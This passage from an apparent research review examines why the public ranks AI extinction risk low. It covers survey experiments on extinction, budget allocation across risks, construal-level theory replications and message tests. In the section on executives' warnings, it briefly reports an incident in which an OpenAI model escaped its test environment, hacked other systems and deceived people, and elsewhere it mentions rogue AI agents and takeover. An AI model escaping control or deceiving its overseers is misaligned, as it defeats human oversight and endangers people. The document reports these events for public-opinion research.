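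There is also good evidence that people care about how bad a disaster could be. Slovic and colleagues reviewed surveys in which people rated the riskiness of many activities and technologies. Experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths in an average year, but the public's ratings also reflected dread, catastrophic potential and threats to future generations. People wanted stricter government regulation of hazards that scored higher on dread. Opponents of nuclear power knew that it had killed few people, but opposed it because of what a large accident might do. This pattern fits the public's strong support for AI safety standards better than numbing does. But people can want strict regulation of a hazard without ranking it as their most important issue.

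### Whether extinction is worse than near-extinction

Extinction also differs from other disasters because it would prevent all future generations from existing. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated this by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a bigger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was much greater.

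Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, 80% dying and 100% dying. Those who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the gap between 80% and 100% meant they saw extinction as uniquely bad.

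Other participants answered altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third version reminded participants that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and have a long future, but not from extinction. A fourth described that future as better than today in every conceivable way, with no war, crime or sadness. The table gives the share in each group who saw extinction as uniquely bad.

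| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and suffering and tend not to think about the long-term consequences. Participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning were somewhat more likely to see extinction as uniquely bad. The main results held up in the American and Oxford samples, except that the sterility version had a smaller effect in the United States, possibly by chance. The group devoted to preventing extinction gave only 28 answers to the original version and came from effective altruism newsletters and similar sources.

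In the original version, most people's answer is correct if only deaths among people now alive count, because the first 80% is four times as many deaths as the last 20%. The answer is a mistake only for someone who also gives weight to future people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates that humanity could have at least 10^16 future lives, over a million times the present population.

The finding therefore does little to explain underweighting by Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit standard, under which most of the benefit goes to people already alive. Someone who sees extinction as only a little worse than the death of 80% of humanity still has a strong reason to prevent it. The reminder and the description of a wonderful future also changed what people were judging, so the higher figures do not show that they already had a strong but unexpressed concern for future generations. The Future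 of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) says that people's views on extinction may be relatively unstable, partly because most have not thought much about it.

### What it would take to put extinction first

Most people say that extinction would be bad and that governments should do more to prevent it. In the first study by Schubert and colleagues, 78% of 183 Americans called extinction bad. On average, participants also rated funding to reduce the risk as more important than funding for other areas of government, such as education and health care. Coleman and colleagues found that 92% of Americans thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. The median American in their 2022 survey thought that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing the risk and should spend 11%. That is higher than the average best level of spending on AI safety in Jones's simulations,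 8.1% of US output, though few respondents can have known clearly what 11% of world income would buy.

The answer again depends on whether people have to compare issues. In the same survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When 251 other Americans ranked eight issues in 2024, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. The pattern is the same in the polls on AI. Since everyone in the ranking exercise had extinction on their list, AI's low ranking in open questions is not just due to people failing to think of it.

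Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to deserve to rank first. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, while the median estimates of the actual chance were 5% and 15%. For 71% of the American and 64% of the Chinese participants, the chance they required was higher than the chance they expected. The samples were small, with 185 Americans and 143 Chinese participants recruited online.

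The experiment with the city of one million counts against the simple explanation that people give extinction a low priority because they think it is not likely enough. After thinking about the city, fewer participants gave an estimate of the chance of extinction that fell short of their own standard for the top priority (63%, down from 75%). Yet their choices between spending on extinction risks and spending on other issues barely changed. If the chance they required had determined their priorities, lowering it should have changed those choices.

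In another experiment, half of the 568 American participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by the size of its consequences. One exercise concerned an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Most learned the method, with 85% getting at least two of three practice questions right, but they gave extinction no higher priority than the other participants. Their median estimate of the likelihood of extinction was lower, at 5% compared with 12%, perhaps because the training made them think more carefully about probabilities.

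Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities are relatively fixed, but their own data give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer other issues) to +3 (strongly prefer reducing extinction risks), the untrained participants in the volcano experiment averaged −0.68, while those in the city experiment who had not considered the city averaged +0.54. The two groups answered similar questions two months apart. The surrounding questions may therefore shift priorities more easily than an argument does.

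People who refuse to put extinction first are also not necessarily wrong, because the cost-benefit standard gives an amount to spend, not a ranking. They may also think that their duty to relieve suffering today is stronger, or that the risk could be reduced in principle but nobody knows how. Coleman and colleagues did not measure these beliefs in detail. In experiments by Jacobs and Matthews, the same doubts about whether prevention works made Americans less willing to pay for long-term policies.

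### Dividing a budget among several risks

Even people who want to prevent extinction can spend money on the wrong risks. Humanity has to survive every extinction risk, so if the risks are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Suppose the chance of surviving one risk is 0.5, the chance of surviving another is 0.9, and there is enough money to add 0.1 to either. Spending it on the worse risk gives an overall chance of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Spending it on the other eliminates that risk but gives only 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50. The money does more good on the worse risk because adding 0.1 to the lower chance raises overall survival by a fifth, rather than a ninth.

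It can make sense to spend on a measure that looks less effective. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two risks with survival chances of 4% and 40%. Raising the 4% to 9% gives a 3.6% chance of surviving both, while raising the 40% to 80% gives 3.2%.

They also proved a general rule for dividing a budget among risks. The rule depends on the ratio of the present chance of surviving each risk to the amount that the whole budget would add to that chance. The lower this ratio, the more the next dollar spent on that risk will do. The example below uses invented numbers and a budget of $100 million.

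| Risk | Chance of survival now | Added by the whole budget | Ratio | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40 points | 0.5 | $65 million |
| B | 40% | 50 points | 0.8 | $35 million |
| C | 90% | 5 points | 18 | $0 |

The money should go to A at first, because A has the lowest ratio. Each $10 million raises A's ratio by 0.1, so after $30 million it reaches 0.8, the same as B's. A and B should then share the remaining $70 million equally. C's ratio is so high that it gets nothing. This division raises humanity's overall chance of survival from 7.2% to 23.8%. An equal three-way split would raise it to only 17.3%. Putting everything into B, where money adds the most percentage points, would raise it to 16.2%.

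In November 2023, Elga and colleagues tested whether people divide money this way. American participants recruited online imagined running an organization for reducing existential risk. For each of three disasters, they read how likely it was and how much the full budget of $100 million would reduce that likelihood. They then divided the money to maximize the chance that none of the disasters would happen. The researchers prepared 120 such problems, and each participant solved six. Of 1,199 recruits, 783 finished and passed an attention check.

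Participants spread the money too evenly across the risks. Elga and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when all the money goes to one risk and about 1.10 when three risks get equal shares. The best divisions averaged 0.83, and the participants' averaged 1.03. Some of this evenness could be an artifact if the researchers calculated entropy from the average answer to each problem, because averaging the answers of people who put most of their money on different risks gives a more even division than those people chose.

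The researchers also estimated how strongly participants responded to each piece of information, compared with the best divisions of the money. Participants responded about 80% as strongly as they should have to how much money could reduce a risk, but only about a quarter as strongly as they should have to the present chance of survival. They therefore gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

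In January 2024, Elga and colleagues tried two ways of making the problem clearer. They told 797 new participants how much the money would raise the chance of avoiding each disaster, instead of how much it would lower the chance of it happening. They told another 492 the factor by which the full budget would multiply the chance of avoiding each disaster, which left them little to calculate. Neither version improved the answers. The multiplying factors seem to have confused people, since 59% of the recruits who saw them failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other versions. Across both experiments, 2,072 people completed the task.

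The mistake matters most when the odds of survival are very poor, as they often were in these problems because the researchers drew the chances at random between 1% and 99%. It matters less under typical expert estimates. If the chance of surviving AI is 90%, as Ord's estimate implies, and the chance of surviving some other risk is 99.9%, raising the first by one percentage point is worth only about 11% more than raising the second by one point. For someone who thinks humanity has only a 50% chance of surviving AI, it is worth about twice as much as raising the second.

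Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each with its effect on the overall chance of survival, so that decision-makers don't have to do the multiplication themselves. The researchers tested only members of the public, fixed the size of the budget, and assumed that each extra dollar is as effective as the last, which is rarely true. Their results could help explain why a government might neglect AI in favor of other extinction risks, but not why voters care more about inflation than about any extinction risk.

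## Experiments on psychological distance

An AI catastrophe can feel remote because it lies in the future, it may never happen, and most people have no contact with the companies that might cause it. Construal-level theory, developed by the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, holds that people think more abstractly about things that seem far off in time, space or likelihood, or that involve people unlike themselves. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) give the example of a friend's wedding in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*. A year ahead, a guest thinks about well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, the guest thinks about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

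Several steps separate this theory from an explanation of why people neglect AI risk.

| Step in the argument | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| An AI catastrophe feels distant | Only indirectly, through polls about AI |
| People think more abstractly about what feels distant | Yes, mostly with everyday activities |
| Abstract thoughts move people less | Partly, in climate experiments that make the danger feel closer |
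| This is why AI gets low priority | No study cited here tests it |

The theory may not imply that abstract thoughts move people less. According to *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered*, it implies that closeness changes how people reach a decision, not how willing they are to act. Abstract thinking draws attention to the purpose of an action, and concrete thinking to the steps involved. Someone who thinks abstractly about AI safety may focus on protecting humanity, while someone who thinks concretely may focus on paperwork and delayed products. A sense of distance could therefore increase support for safety rules as easily as reduce it.

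### An experiment with 32 people, repeated with thousands

In 1998, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday activities, such as locking a door. Some imagined doing them tomorrow and others next year. For each activity, participants chose between a concrete description ("putting a key in the lock") and an abstract one ("securing the house"). Those who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions (d = 0.92).

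To calculate d, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary within each group. A d of 0.92 means that a randomly chosen person who had imagined next year would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The 1998 experiment was too small to give a precise estimate, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 1.66.

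Calderon and colleagues repeated the experiment as part of a much larger project, in which 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions collected usable data from 11,775 people. The project was a registered report, meaning that the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected any data. Each participant took part in one of four experiments, on time, space, likelihood or social closeness.

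The experiment on space repeated one from 2006, in which 68 students in New York imagined doing things in a new apartment, either 3 miles away or 3,000 miles away near Los Angeles. Laboratories elsewhere substituted their own cities. Calderon and colleagues found no suitable originals for the other two types of distance, so they designed new experiments with the same kind of questionnaire. For likelihood, participants imagined helping a friend who had either a 95% or 5% chance of having to move. For social closeness, they imagined the activities being done by someone either similar to or very different from them in age, gender, education and interests.

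The table compares the results with the originals. A positive d means that people gave more abstract answers when the activity was distant, as the theory predicts.

| Type of distance | Original d | New d | Extra abstract answers when distant | New d, adjusted for positive wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.32 out of 19 | 0.12 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.11 out of 13 | 0.03 |
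| Likelihood | – | 0.03 | 0.06 out of 9 | 0.03 |
| Social closeness | – | −0.27 | −1.39 out of 25 | 0.006 |

In the experiment on time, scores averaged 9.41 for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow, with a standard deviation of about 4, so d is 0.32 / 4 = 0.08. A randomly chosen person from the "next year" group would outscore one from the "tomorrow" group only about 52% of the time. Of the four effects, only this one was in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, and its confidence interval (0.003 to 0.16) barely excluded zero.

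The result for social closeness was the opposite of the prediction because of a flaw in the questionnaire. The abstract descriptions tend to sound more positive, and people prefer to describe someone like themselves in positive terms, so they chose more abstract descriptions for the similar person. When Calderon and colleagues controlled for how positive each description sounded, the effect disappeared. The same adjustment raised the effect of time to 0.12, still far below the original effect.

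Small samples probably explain much of the gap between the old and new results. If the 1998 experiment had two groups of 16, any d below about 0.72 would not have been statistically significant. Journals tend to publish significant results, so the small experiments that get published tend to be those that overestimated the effect. Half of the earlier experiments had 70 participants or fewer, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.08 takes nearly 5,000. Calderon and colleagues also cite a 2015 analysis that pooled the published experiments and found a medium-sized effect, and a 2024 reanalysis that corrected for selective publication and found an effect near zero.

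### The dispute over the replication

Defenders of the theory responded in the same journal with *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They argue that many participants were inattentive or were not tested in their native language, and that some translations changed the meaning. They also consider the differences in distance weak, confusing or mixed up with how positive the descriptions sounded. They reanalyzed some of the data and ran a new replication, and found an effect of time in both. Calderon and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their original report addresses several of these objections.

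Inattention does not seem to have hidden a large effect. About 17% of participants misidentified what they had been told to imagine. Without them, the effect of time was still 0.08, although the confidence interval now included zero. Bad translations should have made the results vary between languages and countries, but the researchers found no sign of this. The lack of variation is weaker evidence about non-native speakers, who may have been spread across many samples.

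The objection that the differences in distance were weak is harder to settle. The researchers asked participants to rate how distant the situations from another of the experiments felt, and the ratings for the close and distant versions differed strongly (d between 0.98 and 1.98). The defenders reply that these questions did not test the situations participants had been asked to imagine. They have a point about time, since participants rated how distant "something taking place" next year feels, not how distant painting a room next year feels. For space and likelihood, however, the questions described nearly the same situations as the experiments.

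All four experiments used the same questionnaire, which measures only one kind of abstract thinking. It can detect a large change, since scores differ greatly (d = 1.42) when researchers directly tell people to think abstractly or concretely. But in the experiment on time, five of the 19 activities showed a clear effect in the predicted direction and five in the opposite direction, which suggests that the result depends heavily on which activities researchers choose. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises questions about design and measurement, and recommends using the results to revise the theory instead of declaring it a success or a failure.

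The defenders' new evidence contradicts the replication less than it may seem to, because Calderon and colleagues also found an effect of time. The disagreement is mainly about the size of that effect, and a separate project suggests that effects in this field are generally small. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly selected published studies with samples 2.5 times as large as the originals, 6,513 people in total. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate, and the average effect was equivalent to a d of less than about 0.2. Problems with one questionnaire or a few translations are unlikely to explain failures across so many studies. Distance in time probably makes people think slightly more abstractly, but there is little good evidence that the other kinds of distance do.

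### Whether a long-term danger feels distant

Researchers have applied psychological distance most often to climate change, which, like AI risk, is global and partly in the future. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) systematically examined the literature and concluded from opinion polls that most people think climate change is happening now and close to them. Many researchers nevertheless assume that people see it as distant and consider this an important obstacle to action. *Cognition in Climate Change*, a recent review, still calls distance one of the main barriers.

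*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys in which about 40% of Americans reported that climate change had little or no impact on their communities and expected little in the next 30 years. People also tend to believe that climate change will harm others more than themselves, according to *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement*. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* reports that, in 36 interviews with residents of North Frisia, on the German coast, the same person could describe climate change as near in some respects and far off in others.

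Opinion about AI is similarly mixed. Quinnipiac found Americans much more likely to expect AI to reduce job opportunities in general than to worry about their own jobs, which suggests they believe the harm will fall on other people. Extinction, by contrast, would affect everyone, but voters who already think it likely may still see it as distant in time.

### Whether closeness changes what people support

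*Climate Change From a Distance* cites several studies in which people who saw climate change as more distant were less concerned about it. This doesn't show that distance reduces concern, because people who are already worried may be quicker to notice effects nearby. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* warns that many of the findings behind campaigns to make climate change feel closer are correlations of this kind.

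Experiments that try to make a risk feel closer have had small and uneven effects. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it more than any other method did, but only by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Average belief was already about 86, which left limited room for it to rise.

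Closeness also increased support for climate policies among people who already believed in climate change at least moderately, but had little effect on skeptics. The researchers then let participants have real trees planted by doing a tedious number-screening task. The closeness group planted fewer trees than people who had read an unrelated literary text. This may be partly because the closeness exercise took longer and left people less willing to do more work, although some methods still reduced tree planting after the researchers adjusted for time.

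Sinclair and colleagues tested whether such methods work by reducing distance. They assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 exercises or to a control group. People's intentions to act increased most when they imagined themselves in a bad future that climate action could have prevented. Writing a letter to a child who would read it as an adult was nearly as effective. Neither exercise made climate change feel closer in time, place or social terms. Both made people angrier, and the letter also made them more confident that they could do something.

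In the 63-country experiment, the letter also raised support for policy by 2.6 points, the most of any method tested. Nobel and Hiscox (2025), in *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, read that gain as evidence that reducing social distance works. But the letter did not reduce that distance when Sinclair and colleagues measured it, so the letter probably works for another reason.

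Nobel and Hiscox's experiment shows that a local detail can get people's attention. Before the 2023 wildfire season, an Australian bank emailed 12,985 homeowners in wildfire-prone areas about protecting their property. Naming the recipient's suburb doubled the share who clicked for more information, from 0.48% (31 people) to 0.96% (62 people). Clicking doesn't show that they went on to protect their homes, and the suburb's name may have worked simply by making the email look less like a mass mailing.

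The closest parallel to AI risk comes from two experiments on dangers that most people have never experienced. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story about how an event would affect their own lives. In the first experiment, which had 1,007 adult participants, the treatment group used the system to write about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. In the second, which had 894 participants, the treatment group wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Other participants read an expert's story on the same general topic or used the system to write about something unrelated.

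| Effect of writing a personal story | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of closeness, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Feeling of closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

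The figures are in standard deviations, like d. The stories made both dangers feel closer by almost the same amount. Compared with the expert's story, however, they raised support about three times as much for satellite security as for science funding. A feeling of closeness is therefore a poor guide to how much support will change. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger change for satellite security because it divides people less. They also measured support with more questions in the second experiment, which may explain some of the difference.

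### How much the theory can explain about AI

The replication results allow a rough estimate of how much abstract thinking could lower AI's priority. In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters listed AI among their top two issues. Suppose that the priority people give AI follows a bell curve, with those 6% above some cutoff. Suppose also that distance lowers everyone's priority by as much as it raises abstract thinking, which is a generous assumption. If the effect is 0.92 standard deviations, as in the 1998 experiment, removing it would raise the share from 6% to about 26%. Removing an effect of 0.08 would raise the share to only 7%, and removing one of 0.12 would raise it to about 7.6%.

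An AI catastrophe may feel further away than "next year", so distance could have a larger effect on how people judge it than these experiments found. But Calderon and colleagues found no larger effects in laboratories where participants felt a bigger difference in distance. Unless future experiments find much stronger effects at long distances, construal-level theory can explain very little of the gap between people's concern about AI and the priority they give it.

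A simpler idea, which often accompanies the theory but doesn't depend on it, is that people have few concrete examples of an AI catastrophe to picture. This is close to what Wiener calls unavailability, and it could apply to a danger expected next week as well as to one expected in 2060. The experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues give the idea some support. In the experiment on science funding, among people who knew little about the subject, a personal story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations more than the expert's story did. Among the rest, the difference was almost zero. This fits the idea because people who know little probably have the fewest examples of their own.

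A lack of examples might also explain why, as Jain suggested, the danger stays theoretical for many voters who expect extinction. But the evidence is limited, because participants gave their views just after writing a story, and some of the gain may fade before they next answer a pollster or vote. Extinction is also harder to turn into a personal story than a canceled appointment or a satellite failure, because it leaves no later life to describe. Stories about smaller AI disasters would be easier to write, but they might draw attention to the wrong danger.

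## Experiments that change what people are told about AI risk

If people give AI low priority because they have never heard a convincing case that it is dangerous, a better message should change their minds. Researchers have tested this by showing people headlines, articles, slogans or predicted dates and then asking for their views. A short message usually makes people see AI as somewhat more dangerous. There is much less evidence that it changes which policies they want or how important they consider the issue.

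### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common objection that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to report only the favorable results afterwards.

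Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, the second about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

Everyone then rated several possible outcomes of AI. The February experiment asked whether AI was capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after the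 researchers allowed for the number of tests.

| Rating (scale) | February, 3,000 people | May, 3,000 people | June, 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
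| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but only by about 7% of the length of the five-point scale. The only sign that they distracted people from present harms was the 0.42-point drop in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger June experiment. Most of the other changes in ratings of present harms were small increases.

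In June, participants also rated existential harm as less likely than present harms, and AI as less capable of causing it. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if existential harm means human extinction. The scale may be partly responsible, since someone who rates job losses 8 out of 10 cannot rate extinction as thousands of times worse.

These results are good evidence that a person can worry about both kinds of harm. They are weaker evidence about newspapers and legislatures, because participants could rate every harm as highly as they liked, while editors and committee chairs have limited space and time and must leave something out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulatory attention.

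### Which messages people find most compelling

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly drawn messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas on a rating scale they can give every message a high score.

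Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, which scored well whatever the wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and extinction as the least compelling, and extinction came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

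This method measures only relative appeal. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages still has to call one of them the least compelling. The extinction messages could therefore have had a large effect on people and still ranked last. The survey had no control group, and the researchers did not record whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a representative.

The researchers also have a stake in the answer, because they want to mobilize the public behind AI regulation. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. Their strategy is to campaign on everyday harms, hoping that the resulting laws, such as mandatory testing before release, will also reduce catastrophic risk. They concede that such a campaign might produce only narrow measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

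They offer three reasons why messages about extinction did poorly: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and nothing in their own lives resembles an AI takeover. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of these mechanisms in the case of AI. The result for messages about weapons of mass destruction counts somewhat against the first reason, because those messages also bring mass death to mind. That result fits Quinnipiac's finding that Americans worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone.

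Blue Rose Research ran experiments on more than 1,000 videos between January 2025 and March 2026 to measure how messages affect people's political views. Populist videos about AI and the economy raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. An example script includes a projection that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and a promise of a guaranteed job, health care and housing. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, objects in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the 75% figure has no credible basis. The script also combines a frightening forecast with a generous promise, so its effect cannot be attributed to fear alone.

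### Fear, hope and a public lecture

Johanna Roniger's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, reports an experiment that separated fear from hope more cleanly. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One emphasized the danger, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

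The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest rating, 7 out of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three were not significant. Readers who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, and this belief seemed to matter even more than fear. But the frightening article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development.

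Roniger warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each emotional tone, so other differences between the texts could explain some of the results. People were not randomly assigned to believe that regulation works, so that belief may go along with a general liking for government.

Two other studies surveyed the same people before and after showing them a message, without a control group. For *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, the advocacy group Existential Risk Observatory showed 500 American and Dutch adults an article or video in 2023. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

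In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

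These 89 people were asked, before and after the event, how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Their median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because they chose from broad ranges and the median moved only from one range to the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. The table groups them by how much they had already heard about the subject.

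| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups started with similar estimates, so the more knowledgeable people probably changed theirs less because they had already heard the arguments. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

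The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its estimates before the event were already ten times the 5% median among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. Without a control group, we cannot tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from wanting to agree with a speaker in the room. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but does not remove it. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers.

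### Telling people when powerful AI will arrive

The delay explanation predicts that people will worry more about AI if they learn that it is coming soon. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this prediction for job losses in March 2024. They randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three texts, which said that experts expected job-threatening "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to the abstract of their article, given in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three texts raised concern about unemployment but did not change policy preferences.

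Only the 2060 date significantly increased people's worry about losing jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). If delay were decisive, a nearer date should have worried people more. Under the hyperbolic formula that fits the life-saving experiments by Cropper and colleagues, a harm two years away weighs about six times as much as one 36 years away. Menon and Zhang suspect that 2060 seemed more credible than an upheaval two years away.

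That possibility also weakens the test. The texts did little to change when people expected job losses to occur, so the experiment cannot show how people would react to an early date they believed. An early date may also be more believable now, after more than two years of rapid progress, than in March 2024. Losing a job is a very different harm from a catastrophe, and none of the experiments cited here randomized the date of an AI disaster.

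Many Americans may not need to be told that advanced AI is coming soon. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 US survey in which the median guess was two years until AGI and five until superintelligence, excluding people who answered "never". Some respondents may have thought that chatbots were nearly AGI already. By contrast, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports that most people in a Swedish survey did not expect AI ever to do all jobs as well as humans, and 12% expected it within ten years. For people who think it will never happen, the obstacle is disbelief rather than discounting of a distant event.

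### Executives' warnings and a real incident

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is a rare comparison of expert warnings with an actual event. Engagious, a message-testing firm, held two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about each part.

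The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident. Many were horrified, and a danger that had seemed like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

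This was not a randomized experiment, so the August participants may have differed from those in July. The incident was also not the only change. The August script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanizing. Still, the contrast fits Wiener's idea that people neglect dangers for which they have no example.

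Public awareness also rose over this period. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the group's surveys, which asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. The share who listed AI was 7% in December 2022, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026, after a summer of incidents involving rogue AI agents. The samples had only 300 people from an online panel, so the trend is more reliable than the 34% figure. The group thinks the incidents and AI's faster progress may both have contributed. But technology's share in Gallup's polling barely moved, so awareness of extinction risk from AI can rise without people giving it a higher priority.

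### How the alternatives on offer change support

Other tests keep the subject the same and change the choices offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors stronger AI rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters recruited from online panels. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), shows majority support for federal oversight in all eight questions on the subject. Support was highest, at 78%, for mandatory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation, and lowest, at 59%, for national security tests of the strongest models.

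Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. When voters had to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory standards, 21% did. Support for a ban on local data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the other option included safety rules.

The eight questions concerned different proposals, so the range of results across them does not cleanly measure the effect of framing. The descriptions also favored the group's preferred answer. The standards were described as stopping people from using AI to make biological weapons, while the option of no regulation was described as leaving responsibility for illegal activity with users. The most popular idea, a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, won 86% in a question that mentioned no drawbacks. These results support the conclusion that most voters prefer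 some rules to none, but they do not show how much voters would give up for them.

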